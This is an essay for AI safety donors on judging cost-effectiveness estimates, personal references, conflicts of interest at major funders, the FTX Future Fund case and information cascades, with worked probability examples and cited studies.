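Larsen thought that even his terrible estimates were better than nothing. People can reason well about a project and still miss that it achieves little, and estimating its effects in numbers is one way to notice. He believed that ten hours of work on each example would narrow the uncertainty a lot. That seems right for the chance that the law passes, since anyone can count how often similar bills pass, but ten hours isn't enough to work out how much of the alignment problem researchers have solved.

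In the same thread, forum member CEvans accepted that estimates help people clarify their own views, but thought a final figure would mislead donors who know less about the field. CEvans couldn't tell, for example, what it meant for alignment to be 50% of what humanity needs. Stuart Buck, another commenter, objected that people can justify any grant by adjusting the probabilities.

Publishing the inputs to a rough estimate can help others catch errors, but readers may be misled in the meantime. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) attributed a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety. The group's real figure was 25%, about 33 times as high. Hazem had used the AI model Claude to find sources and probably hadn't checked the number. A member of Samotsvety spotted the error because the input was public, but the correction came almost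 six weeks after the post, and an ordinary reader would have had no reason to doubt the figure before then.

Estimates can also lose their caveats when they are repeated. When Austin Chen and Abramovitch published the YouTube comparison in Manifund's newsletter, Chen mentioned that Manifund might run a fellowship for video creators at Mox. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* later promoted such a programme with a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, which it called "remarkable efficiency". But results from established channels are a poor guide to how 20 newcomers will do, some of whom will give up. A reader of the original comparison had already pointed out that any judgement of video-making as a whole has to include the channels that failed.

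Even Sempere has lost some of his enthusiasm. In July 2026, he released *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an old piece on how cost-effective a project should be to deserve funding (Sempere, 2026). He doubted he could write it today, because he no longer thought it worth the effort given how funding institutions behave.

Donors making their own choices don't need to persuade an institution, so an estimate can still be worth an hour or two of work. CEvans suggested that charities publish their own estimates, with the assumptions behind them. A donor can ask a group for its estimate, then ask which input it trusts least and what would change its mind. A donor who can't judge that input should disregard the final figure and give to the group whose earlier steps are easier to check.

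## Personal references and trust networks

When a donor can't check a step in an estimate, someone who has watched the group work may be able to. A former colleague knows whether a researcher finishes projects, and a congressional aide knows whether a lobbyist is worth meeting. Much AI safety funding depends on vouching, which means endorsing a person or project based on personal knowledge.

### Why funders rely on vouching

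Many AI safety groups consist of a few people with little history together, so judging the group mostly means judging its founders. Their research is often too technical for a donor to assess. Candid opinions also tend to stay private, for the reasons Austin Chen gave in Trazzi's thread, so donors usually have to ask for them.

Institutions rely on vouching too. The research group FAR.AI makes grants to academics and independent researchers, using $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to its page *Grantmaking*, it has little capacity to evaluate applications, so for now it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, though it plans to open public calls for proposals. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted open applications but also relied on personal recommendations, as in Shahar Avin's case.

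Networks can fund people quickly. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, let more than 100 regrantors recommend grants from their own budgets and usually approved the grants within 72 hours. One regrantor read a promising paper on biological weapons by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. According to the fund's June 2022 update, it approved the grant within a day, which gave Leach time to choose it over a job at a law firm.

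Donors can also learn things through their networks that applications leave out. Zvi thinks the best places to give are those where the donor has local knowledge, especially if the case is hard to explain to a large funder.

People who vouch for someone also put their own reputation at risk. If they recommend a founder who turns out to be dishonest, others will trust their next recommendation less. This deterrent works best when failures become visible quickly. If it takes ten years for a research plan to prove useless, few people will remember who praised it.

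### What a reference can establish

Referees can speak with authority about what they have seen, which may include whether someone is honest about setbacks, knows the subject, and did the work they claim to have done, but nobody has seen whether that work reduces the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose a researcher wants money to improve a test for deceptive AI models. A former colleague may be able to confirm that she built the first version in four months and told her funder promptly when part of it failed. But he can't confirm that AI companies will use the test, or that using it will prevent a disaster. If he calls her project the most important in the field, the donor should ask for his reasons and judge them like any other argument.

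### Evidence on people close to the applicant

The best evidence that acquaintances know something useful comes from small businesses in India. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked about 1,300 owners to rank their neighbours' ability to make good use of a grant, and gave $100 to a randomly chosen third of the owners. The average return on the extra money was 9.4% a month, but owners whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third earned between 24% and 30%. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, later found a minor coding error in the study that didn't change its conclusions.

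VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (2019) reports that researchers told half the owners their rankings would influence who received a grant, and that those owners favoured family and friends more. Paying people for accurate answers almost eliminated this favouritism. An AI safety donor has no final outcome to check answers against, but can ask who does the best work in a field before mentioning a particular grant.

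Reviewers of research funding applications seem both to know more about applicants they are close to and to favour them. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) studied almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because good researchers get more citations, Li compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

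Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. These close reviewers were biased but also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. The final version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that the benefits of their expertise at least match the harm from their bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), excluding close reviewers would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

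The case for relying on reviewers close to the applicant looks much weaker when the tie is national rather than professional. In *Homophily in grant evaluations*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026) compared the scores that different reviewers gave the same proposal across 37,073 applications to the European Research Council, adjusting for how generous each reviewer usually was. Reviewers who shared both the applicant's citizenship and country of work scored the project 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale at the first stage.

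These reviewers gave more very high scores but no more very low ones. This looks more like favouritism than better knowledge of the applicants, which should have led to more of both. The gap also remained after the researchers accounted for shared topics and co-authors.

The kind of tie also matters within a profession. *The determinants of academic career advancement* (2018) describes earlier research by Zinovyeva and Bagues on academic promotions in Spain. Candidates with weak links to their evaluators did better after promotion than those with no links. Candidates with strong links, such as a shared university or a past collaboration, did worse both before and after promotion. Expertise without a personal tie can make people stricter. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose field was closer to the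 applicant's gave harsher evaluations.

None of these researchers studied AI safety grants, and Li measured quality by citations and publications, which matter less to an AI safety donor than reducing risk. Still, the results suggest that the best referee is someone who knows the person's work well but isn't a close friend or regular collaborator.

### Five questions for a referee

A donor can ask the following questions in a 15-minute call:

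- How do you know this person? The answer shows how much the referee could have seen, and whether friendship might be a conflict of interest.
- What did you see yourself? "She rewrote our failing experiment in a week" is first-hand evidence. "Everyone says she's brilliant" is not.
- Who disagrees with you, and why? A referee who can explain a critic's view fairly has probably thought about it. One who knows of no critics may not have looked for any.
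- Whom else should I ask? The most useful name is often a former employee or a funder who didn't renew a grant.
- Have you given this project money, or would you gain if it got some? A gift shows that the referee meant the praise, but it also gives the referee a reason to want the project rescued.

It is better to speak to referees separately, before they hear each other's views. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 projects and then saw other people's scores. The evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones. A donor who opens a call by repeating someone else's criticism may therefore lead the referee to repeat it too.

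For a $2,000 gift, one call or a short email exchange is probably enough. A donor giving $50,000 can reasonably speak to three or four people, including at least one the group didn't suggest.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Several endorsements are much stronger evidence than one if the referees reached their opinions independently. Suppose a donor thinks a project has a 20% chance of being good, and each referee is three times as likely to endorse a good project as a poor one. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Each independent endorsement multiplies the odds by three, so three endorsements raise them to 27 to 4, or a chance of about 87%.

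Now suppose that only one referee has worked with the project's founder, and the other two are repeating the first referee's opinion. The three endorsements then count as one piece of evidence, and the odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

References can be weak evidence when a project chooses its own referees. Suppose ten people know a project, and each would independently endorse it with a probability of 90% if it is good and 30% if it is poor. If the founder can predict who will endorse it, a good project will almost always be able to supply three favourable references, but a poor one will also manage it about 62% of the time. If a donor initially thought the project had a 20% chance of being good, the three references would raise that only to about 29%.

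| What the donor has heard | Chance that the project is good |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| One endorsement from a referee the donor chose | about 43% |
| Three endorsements that repeat one person's opinion | about 43% |
| Three independent endorsements from referees the donor chose | about 87% |
| Three endorsements from referees the project chose out of ten | about 29% |

In this example, three references from the project's own list are worth less than one from a person the donor picked. Evidence from the Swiss National Science Foundation is consistent with this. Severin, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, analysed 38,250 reviews of the foundation's grant applications. Reviewers suggested by applicants gave scores about half a point higher on a six-point scale, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the research field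 and the applicant's age. The foundation had already screened out recent co-authors and people from the same institution. It has since stopped letting applicants suggest reviewers.

A donor can check whether three endorsements are independent by asking each referee where they first heard about the project and what convinced them. If all three mention the same demonstration, they have at least formed their own views of it, so their opinions together are worth more than one endorsement but less than three. If two of them mention a conversation with the third, the donor should count all three as one endorsement.

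### People whom nobody can vouch for

Members of a trust network can't recommend people they have never met. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a forum discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, one commenter guessed that researchers who mainly work online are slightly more isolated and so lack references, but didn't think this made a large difference. The difference could be larger for people who live far from the field's main centres or haven't taken part in its training programmes.

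Small advantages can accumulate for people who already have connections. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub estimate that at the European Research Council, each additional panel member who shares an applicant's citizenship and country of work is associated with a one percentage point higher chance of funding, compared with an average chance of 14.2%. They can't be sure that the match causes the difference. Applicants from the five countries with the most applications also have about three times as many such members on their panels as other applicants do.

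Li worries that this may deter people who haven't applied yet. In an interview with the American Economic Association, she said that a student from a minority group or a rural college might see a clubby field and decide not to enter it. Funders have no record of projects that never start, so nobody can count this loss.

An open application process does less than one might expect to bring in people from outside a funder's network. In 2022, the Future Fund advertised widely for three weeks, received over 1,700 applications and funded 69. It had hoped to attract founders from outside its usual circles, but most of the applications that interested it came from people who already worked in its areas or belonged to the effective altruism community. Outsiders may have had weaker ideas, or staff may have found it easier to trust plans from people who wrote and thought as they did.

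A donor can partly make up for this by judging researchers by their work instead of their references. The donor might ask a specialist to read an unknown researcher's paper with the name removed. If the paper looks good, a small first grant for a defined piece of work would give the researcher a record that someone can vouch for later.

### Critics who stay silent

References lean towards praise because the field has few funders and employers, and a critic may later need a grant or a job from the person they criticized. Critics may also want to spare a group that is doing its best, which is one reason a group may be missing from Zvi's lists.

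A donor will hear more by asking questions that allow mild criticism. Few people will call a colleague incompetent, but many will say which of two groups they would fund first, or what sort of manager a founder needs to work with. The donor should promise confidentiality and keep the promise. A refusal to comment is only weak evidence against a group, because many people refuse to comment on anyone.

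Anonymous criticism deserves attention when it is specific. A claim that a group missed its last three deadlines is worth checking whoever made it, and the donor can ask the group about them without mentioning the critic. An anonymous claim that a founder is untrustworthy is much harder to act on. The critic might be a rival or a frightened employee, and two anonymous comments might come from the same person.

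### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund shows how a whole network can trust the wrong person. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, whose wealth one estimate put at more than $22 billion (Fortune, 2022). The fund launched in February 2022 and shut down that November, when FTX collapsed and more than $8 billion of customers' money went missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

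Several of Sam Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had warned people about him years before FTX collapsed. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that in April 2018, executives at his trading firm, Alameda Research, confronted him with a document accusing him of gross negligence and lying, and asked him to resign as chief executive. When he refused, the rest of the management team left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

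According to TIME's sources, Alameda co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three prominent effective altruists: philosopher Will MacAskill, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund. Sources said leaders played down the warnings as ordinary startup quarrels or "he said-she said". MacAskill declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while an independent investigation was under way.

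One early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and his closeness to MacAskill had discouraged people from speaking out, particularly those who wanted to work in the movement later. Reporters gave several sources anonymity for similar reasons, but checked their accounts against emails and the 2018 document, which few donors could do.

In 2022, Bankman-Fried was interested in buying Twitter with Elon Musk, who texted MacAskill to ask whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" Full answers to the five questions would have given Musk more information. MacAskill and Bankman-Fried had been friends since 2013. MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, which gave about $33 million to organizations connected to him. Most of Alameda's first management team disagreed with his opinion of Bankman-Fried.

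Even a thorough reference check might not have uncovered the fraud. None of the early employees who spoke to TIME had foreseen it, and prosecutors date its start to 2019, after most of the warnings. But a careful listener in 2018 could have learned that several people who had worked closely with Bankman-Fried considered him dishonest. That was reason enough for people not to vouch for him and for charities not to base their budgets on his promises.

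Many did depend on those promises. After FTX collapsed, some recipients had no funding and others feared having to repay their grants, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. The Future Fund had spread decisions among more than 100 regrantors so that one person's mistake would affect only a few grants, but all of the regrantors' budgets came from the same man.

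A donor can learn little from his fraud about whether the regrantors chose well, because it didn't make a regrantor's knowledge of a promising student any less accurate. By mid-June 2022, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, though more than half of the regrantors hadn't recommended anything yet. According to the fund's update, staff wouldn't otherwise have known about most of these opportunities and thought them about as good as the fund's other grants. Staff would probably have been happy to make about 80% of them, by value, without deferring to the regrantor.

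These are the fund's own impressions after four months, before most of the projects could show results. It planned a more systematic review from October but collapsed in November. A donor deciding whether to trust regrantors today could do a small part of that review by looking up what became of a few recipients. The fund's AI grants included $37,500 for Thomas Kwa's safety research and up to $490,000 for a summer programme that taught machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students.

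## Checking for conflicts of interest

The people who know most about an AI safety group often have a personal stake in it. They may work there, live with someone who does, or depend on the same funder. An adviser has a conflict of interest when such a stake could influence their advice. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers perceived conflicts as well as actual ones. This broader standard also suits donors, because an outsider can seldom tell whether a friendship has changed someone's judgment.

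A donor needs to know about an adviser's conflict of interest because it affects how far to trust the advice and in which direction the advice is likely to be wrong. Having a conflict isn't misconduct, and the adviser may still be right.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid for anyone who stays in the field. The forum member who reviewed AI safety research every year from 2016 to 2021 began with very strict standards and criticized people with looser ones. This was easy while the reviewer had few ties. By 2021 the reviewer had many, and a separate ethical obligation prevented disclosing some of them individually. The reviewer instead warned readers that year to assume a possible conflict with every group. The warning was honest, but it didn't help readers decide which verdicts to discount more.

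### Jobs and board seats

An adviser who works for a group has a reason to praise it. For example, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI, were recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, in which MIRI was an applicant. In the fund's 2021 round, recommenders with a conflict could answer questions about a group but had to stay out of other discussions of it and couldn't recommend money for it. If the same rule applied in 2025, neither man could recommend any of MIRI's $1.6 million. The rule hurts applicants less than one might expect, because other recommenders can make up for those who step aside, as the Freedom Track did for MIRI.

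Some ties are harder to spot. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, and its announcement lists MIRI as the receiving charity for half of that. Recommenders on the Main Track, where Soares and Bourgon served, supplied $251,000 of the total, but the announcement doesn't record whether the two took part in that decision. A donor who looked only for MIRI's own entry would miss the connection, so it helps to check both the project and the charity receiving the money.

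Board seats can create conflicts of interest too. In his 2025 list, Zvi made Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and the conference venue Lighthaven, his top pick in any category. Before praising the group at length, he wrote that he was "conflicted here" because he sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, which used to be Lightcone's parent organization and still has some ties to it. He also disclosed that he publishes on LessWrong and has known everyone involved for a long time.

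### Asking for money for one's own work

Zvi's 2025 list opens with a section called "Organizations that Are Literally Me". It covers his blog and Balsa Research, which he founded, and he gives both his highest confidence rating. He wrote that he didn't intend to take pay from Balsa unless it received much larger donations for that purpose. The blog does support him, though he told readers he was financially comfortable and that they should feel no pressure to give.

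Zvi's rating of Balsa, his own organization, is clearly not independent advice, so this conflict is one of the easier ones to handle. He knows enough about Balsa to rate it, but he is among the people least likely to conclude that it is a poor choice. A donor can ignore the rating and judge Balsa's plans directly.

The order of a post can influence readers even if they know about the conflict. Zvi began his December 2026 post with Balsa's appeal for $650,000 and put his other recommendations after it. Someone with only ten minutes might read about shipping law and never reach the AI safety groups.

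Balsa Research's *Keeping Up Against the Joneses* (2025) raises the possibility that Zvi could use Balsa, with separate funding, to help guide new philanthropic money arriving in 2026. If that happens, donors would need to know whether anyone who pays for the advice also runs a group that Zvi rates.

### Fees on the money directed

Oliver Habryka expected Lightcone Commons to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. If funders had followed evaluators for all of that money and paid the full rates, evaluators would have earned $300,000 to $500,000 from their 2% fee, and the platform would have earned $450,000 to $750,000 from its 3% fee. The real figures are probably lower, because the largest funders get a discount and funders can also choose projects themselves.

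Evaluators earn the same 2% whichever project gets the money, so the fee gives them no reason to prefer one over another. But they earn more when they attract more money, so an evaluator who thinks a funder should wait a year, or give outside the platform, loses income by saying so.

Unpaid advisers can have conflicts of interest too, because the people who can afford to advise for free often have a salary from a funder or a group in the field. The fee is also modest for most evaluators. *Lightcone Commons* suggests a minimum of 40 to 50 hours of work. A new evaluator who puts in that minimum and directs $200,000 would earn $4,000, or at most $80 to $100 an hour. One who directs $2 million in the same time would earn ten times as much, so the incentive is strongest for the most popular evaluators.

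Zvi is one of these evaluators. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he urged funders to join the platform and disclosed both that he would be an evaluator and that evaluators receive 2%. But he mentioned the two facts several paragraphs apart, so readers had to put them together to see that he would earn more if they followed his advice.

Some funders bring their own evaluators, which raises the question of who should get the 2% fee. Caleb Parikh is an evaluator and also runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which planned to put about $2 million into the first round. If the fund followed his recommendations, the fee would be about $40,000. Habryka suggests that when a funder already employs the evaluator, either the fee should go to the funder or the platform should waive it, but he leaves that decision to the funder and the evaluator. Donors to the fund can ask what it decided.

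### The waived fee

When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its managers, who included Habryka, planned to send about $2 million of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, Parikh wrote that Lightcone had agreed to waive both fees to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. On $2 million, the waiver was worth about $100,000.

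A commenter welcomed the waiver but thought it left the more important bias in place, because in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people handing out the money. The commenter considered this unavoidable and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it.

The commenter is right about the relative sizes. The waiver removed a possible gain of $100,000, while the choice of recipients affects the whole $2 million. Lightcone also benefited in a way that no waiver could remove, because a new platform needs funders. Jaan Tallinn's $10 million depended on others matching it. They planned to contribute about $14.3 million in total, so the fund's money helped meet the condition, though the other contributors would have met it without the fund if they had all given what they planned.

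Parikh defends the arrangement by saying that donors had trusted the fund's managers to choose grants, and that he, Habryka and perhaps others would still help choose them through the platform. That is a good reason for the managers to stay involved, but it doesn't show donors which recipients the managers know personally. The fund could address the commenter's concern by publishing a list of the grants it paid for and noting any close tie between a recipient and the people who chose it.

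### Dependence on a funder

An adviser may hesitate to criticize a funder that pays their salary or might later. This is a common problem in AI safety because Coefficient Giving supplies most of the money. The same conflict can bias advice about other groups. For example, a researcher whose employer has just applied for a grant may not want to tell a donor that the funder's favourite project is failing.

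*EA Funds organisational update* (Parikh, writing as calebp, 2023) announced that EA Funds would distance itself from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and that Open Philanthropy would match donations to EA Funds. A fund can accept matching money and still make independent decisions, but the two announcements together show how hard it was to become independent of the largest funder without accepting its help.

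Donors can't always find out who pays an adviser. Anonymous supporters fund Zvi's full-time writing, so readers can't check whether any of them also run, fund or own part of an organization he writes about. He says they never try to influence his decisions. That may be true, and having a few patrons who ask for nothing could leave him freer than most people in the field.

### Friends and housemates

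Many people in AI safety live and socialize together, so grantmakers often know applicants outside work. EA Funds has explained its rules with a hypothetical case in which an applicant for a research grant lives with the only grantmaker who understands that area of research, and the other grantmakers are too busy or have poor judgment. EA Funds would discuss the conflict carefully and perhaps bring in someone from outside, but it might still make the grant.

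One fund manager described becoming less strict with experience. At first, the manager stepped aside for even small conflicts. Later, the manager would always step aside for a romantic relationship, very probably for a shared employer or home, and probably for a close friendship, but would disclose weaker ties and still take part.

This scale is sensible, but outsiders can't apply it themselves, because public profiles show employment but usually not friendships or living arrangements. A donor can usually learn about those only by asking.

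### Ties to AI companies

People who own shares in an AI company may lose money if a charity succeeds in slowing the company down. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first investment round and that Dustin Moskovitz had taken part. The two men have since supplied much of the money for AI safety charities, so an adviser who depends on either of them may have reason to be gentle with Anthropic. Their investments don't show that their grants favour the company, and Tallinn also funds MIRI, which wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligent AI.

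A company's former employees may have agreed not to criticize it. According to Zvi, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, gave up what looked like most of his net worth to keep his right to speak about OpenAI after he left. Zvi believes this eventually allowed other people at OpenAI to speak too. Until then, a donor who asked a former employee about the company's safety work might have taken silence for approval.

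The same issue affects the Anthropic employees who are about to start giving. Zvi encourages employees of AI companies to compare notes with colleagues they trust, which could save them a lot of work. But those colleagues own the same stock and may hold the same view of the company's critics. An employee considering a group that campaigns for a pause should also speak to someone who has never worked at an AI company.

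### What the written rules require

Funders mainly guard against conflicts of interest through disclosure (telling someone about the conflict) and recusal (staying out of the decision). Three major funders have different rules on who is told about a conflict and when a person must recuse themselves.

Coefficient Giving requires grant investigators to keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests and to update it at least once a year. The list covers family, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports them financially. The legal team then recommends a response, such as telling the grant's other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer, or removing the investigator from the case. Staff must disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse. Coefficient Giving also discourages staff from joining the boards of groups it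 might fund.

An earlier version of the policy from Open Philanthropy lacks the section on boards but gives clearer examples, such as an employee who investigates a grant to a friend or has a spouse who is an executive at a group that receives money.

EA Funds once posted a beta version of its internal conflict-of-interest rules to the Effective Altruism Forum. Managers with a conflict had to tell the fund's chair, though they didn't have to specify the relationship. By default they couldn't discuss the grant or vote on it, and they lost access to the evaluation so that colleagues could write freely. They could still give information, as an outside referee would. Penalties for breaking the rules ranged from a warning to removal from the fund and the return of grant money.

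The Long-Term Future Fund had earlier drafted nearly the opposite approach. Its managers thought few conflicts should stop someone from taking part, and planned to make up for this by publishing all relevant conflicts when they recommended a grant. A manager would have had to step aside from decisions involving a current romantic partner, or one they had separated from less than a year before.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes the least about conflicts. *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* describes how recommenders and funders reach their decisions but doesn't cover conflicts. The 2021 rule is public only because a recommender wrote about that round.

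| Funder | Who hears about a conflict | When a person must step aside | What the rules leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | The legal team, the person's manager and others who approve the grant | Decided case by case | Automatic recusal, even for a partner; public notice of conflicts on each grant; the interests of its main donors |
| EA Funds (beta rules) | The fund's chair, or the executive director if the chair has the conflict | By default, with exceptions if nobody else can judge the grant well | Any duty to tell donors about conflicts or recusals |
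| Survival and Flourishing Fund (2021 practice) | Not published | Whenever a recommender has a conflict | A public definition of a conflict; a record of who stepped aside; the funder's own interests |

None of these rules would let a donor find out who recused themselves from a particular grant. The problem is worst at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because three of its twelve recommenders in 2025 were anonymous. The Lightcone Commons launch post has no rule about whether evaluators may recommend their own employers.

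Recusal can also be weaker than it sounds, because a conflicted manager who remains the main source of information may in effect still decide. When the Long-Term Future Fund shared its draft, a forum member pointed out that a judge who steps aside takes no part in either the debate or the vote, and suggested having other managers research the application themselves. But another participant had already noted that if only the conflicted manager understands the project, the others must take that person's word or give up some of the best grants.

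### Whether disclosure is enough

Disclosure takes little effort and lets donors discount what they hear, but one experiment suggests that it can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students at Carnegie Mellon University to guess the value of jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students acted as advisers, who could examine the jars up close before sending the guessers a suggested value.

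The researchers paid some advisers according to how accurate the guesses were. They paid the others more when the guesses were high, which gave those advisers a conflict of interest. In one of the conflicted groups, the guessers knew how their advisers earned money. The average results were these:

| How advisers earned more | Did guessers know? | Advisers' suggestion | Guessers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
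| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led conflicted advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4.00. The guessers discounted the advice by only $2.67 more, so their estimates rose by $1.33. They also earned less than guessers who knew nothing about the conflict. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they may feel less guilty about biased advice once they have given a warning.

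In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found a similar pattern with estimates of house prices. Other experiments have been less discouraging. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found neither harm nor benefit from disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid one, and they gave better advice as a result.

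None of these experiments were about charity. Students who advise a stranger about a jar of coins have little reputation to lose, while Zvi's readers can remember his recommendations next year. Most AI safety advisers also care whether the money does good. On the other hand, the people guessing could have soon learned what was in the jar, and a donor may never learn whether an AI safety grant reduced any risk. The experiments give donors good reason not to treat a disclosure as a guarantee of honesty, but they don't show how much to discount Zvi's praise for Lightcone.

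Disclosing a conflict can also make advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advisers less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure fell when people could decide in private. A donor is therefore better off waiting until after a call with a conflicted adviser to promise any money.

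Removing a conflict is often better than disclosing it. Zvi reports that Tallinn set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely to have others make his donation decisions, so that he could talk to people without wondering whether they wanted his money. Small donors can do something similar by giving anonymously or by asking for opinions before they mention that they plan to donate.

### When people without ties know least

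A donor who ignored everyone with a conflict of interest would lose much of the best information in the field. Coefficient Giving's policy says that staff members' connections give them useful context, and EA Funds preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict to a much worse one or none. Li's research on medical grants supports this view, since it found that reviewers close to an applicant were better informed as well as biased.

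Suppose a donor thinks a project has a 20% chance of being good, then hears one endorsement. The figures below are invented.

| Who endorses the project | Chance they would endorse a good project | Chance they would endorse a poor one | Chance that the project is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert with no ties | 90% | 30% | about 43% |
| An expert who is the founder's friend | 95% | 60% | about 28% |
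| An outsider who knows little | 60% | 45% | 25% |

The friend's endorsement is worth much less than the independent expert's but slightly more than the outsider's. If the friend were loyal enough to endorse 80% of poor projects, the endorsement would raise the chance that the project is good to only about 23%, and the donor would do better to ask the outsider.

Criticism from a friend is much stronger evidence than praise. With the table's figures, the friend would decline to endorse only 5% of good projects but 40% of poor ones, so a refusal would lower the chance that the project is good from 20% to about 3%. When a conflicted adviser says something against their own interest, the donor should usually take it seriously.

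### A checklist for donors

Before acting on a recommendation, a donor can ask the adviser, or look up, the following:

- Do you, your partner or a close friend work for this group, sit on its board, or receive money through it?
- Will you earn more if I follow your advice?
- Who pays you, and have you ever criticized them in public?
- Do you own shares in an AI company, or have you signed anything that limits what you can say about one?
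- Did anyone step aside from this decision, and who made it instead?
- Where would you give if this group didn't exist?

For a small gift, the first two questions are usually enough. If the adviser discloses a serious conflict but clearly knows the group well, the donor should use the adviser's facts but not the rating. For instance, Zvi recommends Lightcone and claims that its work costs roughly $3 million a year, partly covered by venue income. The donor can ask Lightcone for its accounts, then ask a researcher with no ties to it how much they would miss LessWrong.

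The donor can also look for support from people with different ties. In the 2025 round, the Main Track recommended $1,245,000 for Lightcone, while the Freedom Track, where Zvi served, recommended only $26,000. Most of the support therefore didn't come from Zvi's track, although some of the Main Track's recommenders may have ties of their own. If the donor can't find an independent supporter, a small gift or a donation to the adviser's second choice is safer than a large gift based on one friend's word.

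## Herding and information cascades

Advisers with no conflict of interest can still mislead a donor if they have all copied one another. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and stop using their own information. Herding is a looser term for doing what others do because they are doing it.

Two influential economics papers from 1992 use models to show how people who reason sensibly can follow one another into a mistake. Banerjee wrote *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch wrote *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

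### How a cascade starts

Suppose donors give one after another to one of two research groups, Alder and Birch. One group is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Every donor investigates privately and reaches the right answer 70% of the time. Donors can see earlier gifts but not the reasons for them. (The groups and the numbers are illustrative.)

The first donor has only their own evidence and follows it. The second donor can work out what the first one found. If the second donor's evidence agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and in this version of the model a donor with balanced evidence follows their own.

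Suppose the first two donors both chose Alder, but the third donor's evidence favours Birch. That makes two pieces of evidence for Alder and one for Birch, so Alder has a 70% chance of being the better group. The third donor sensibly gives to Alder, and would have done so whatever they had found, so the fourth donor learns nothing from their gift. The fourth donor faces the same choice as the third and copies too, as does everyone after them.

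The first two donors are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they split, and the third and fourth donors choose as if they were the first two. Since a split only delays the result, the chance that the donors settle on the worse group is 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. This chance stays the same however many donors follow. By the time ten people have given, the chance that no cascade has started is only about 1%.

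| How the choice is made | Chance of picking the worse group |
|---|---|
| One donor decides alone | 30% |
| Many donors choose in turn and see earlier gifts | about 16% |
| Nine donors decide independently and take a majority vote | about 10% |
| Twenty-five donors do the same | about 2% |

After 49 gifts to Alder and none to Birch, the chance that Alder is better is about 84%, because only the first two gifts carried any information. A newcomer who sees all 49 gifts might feel almost certain about Alder.

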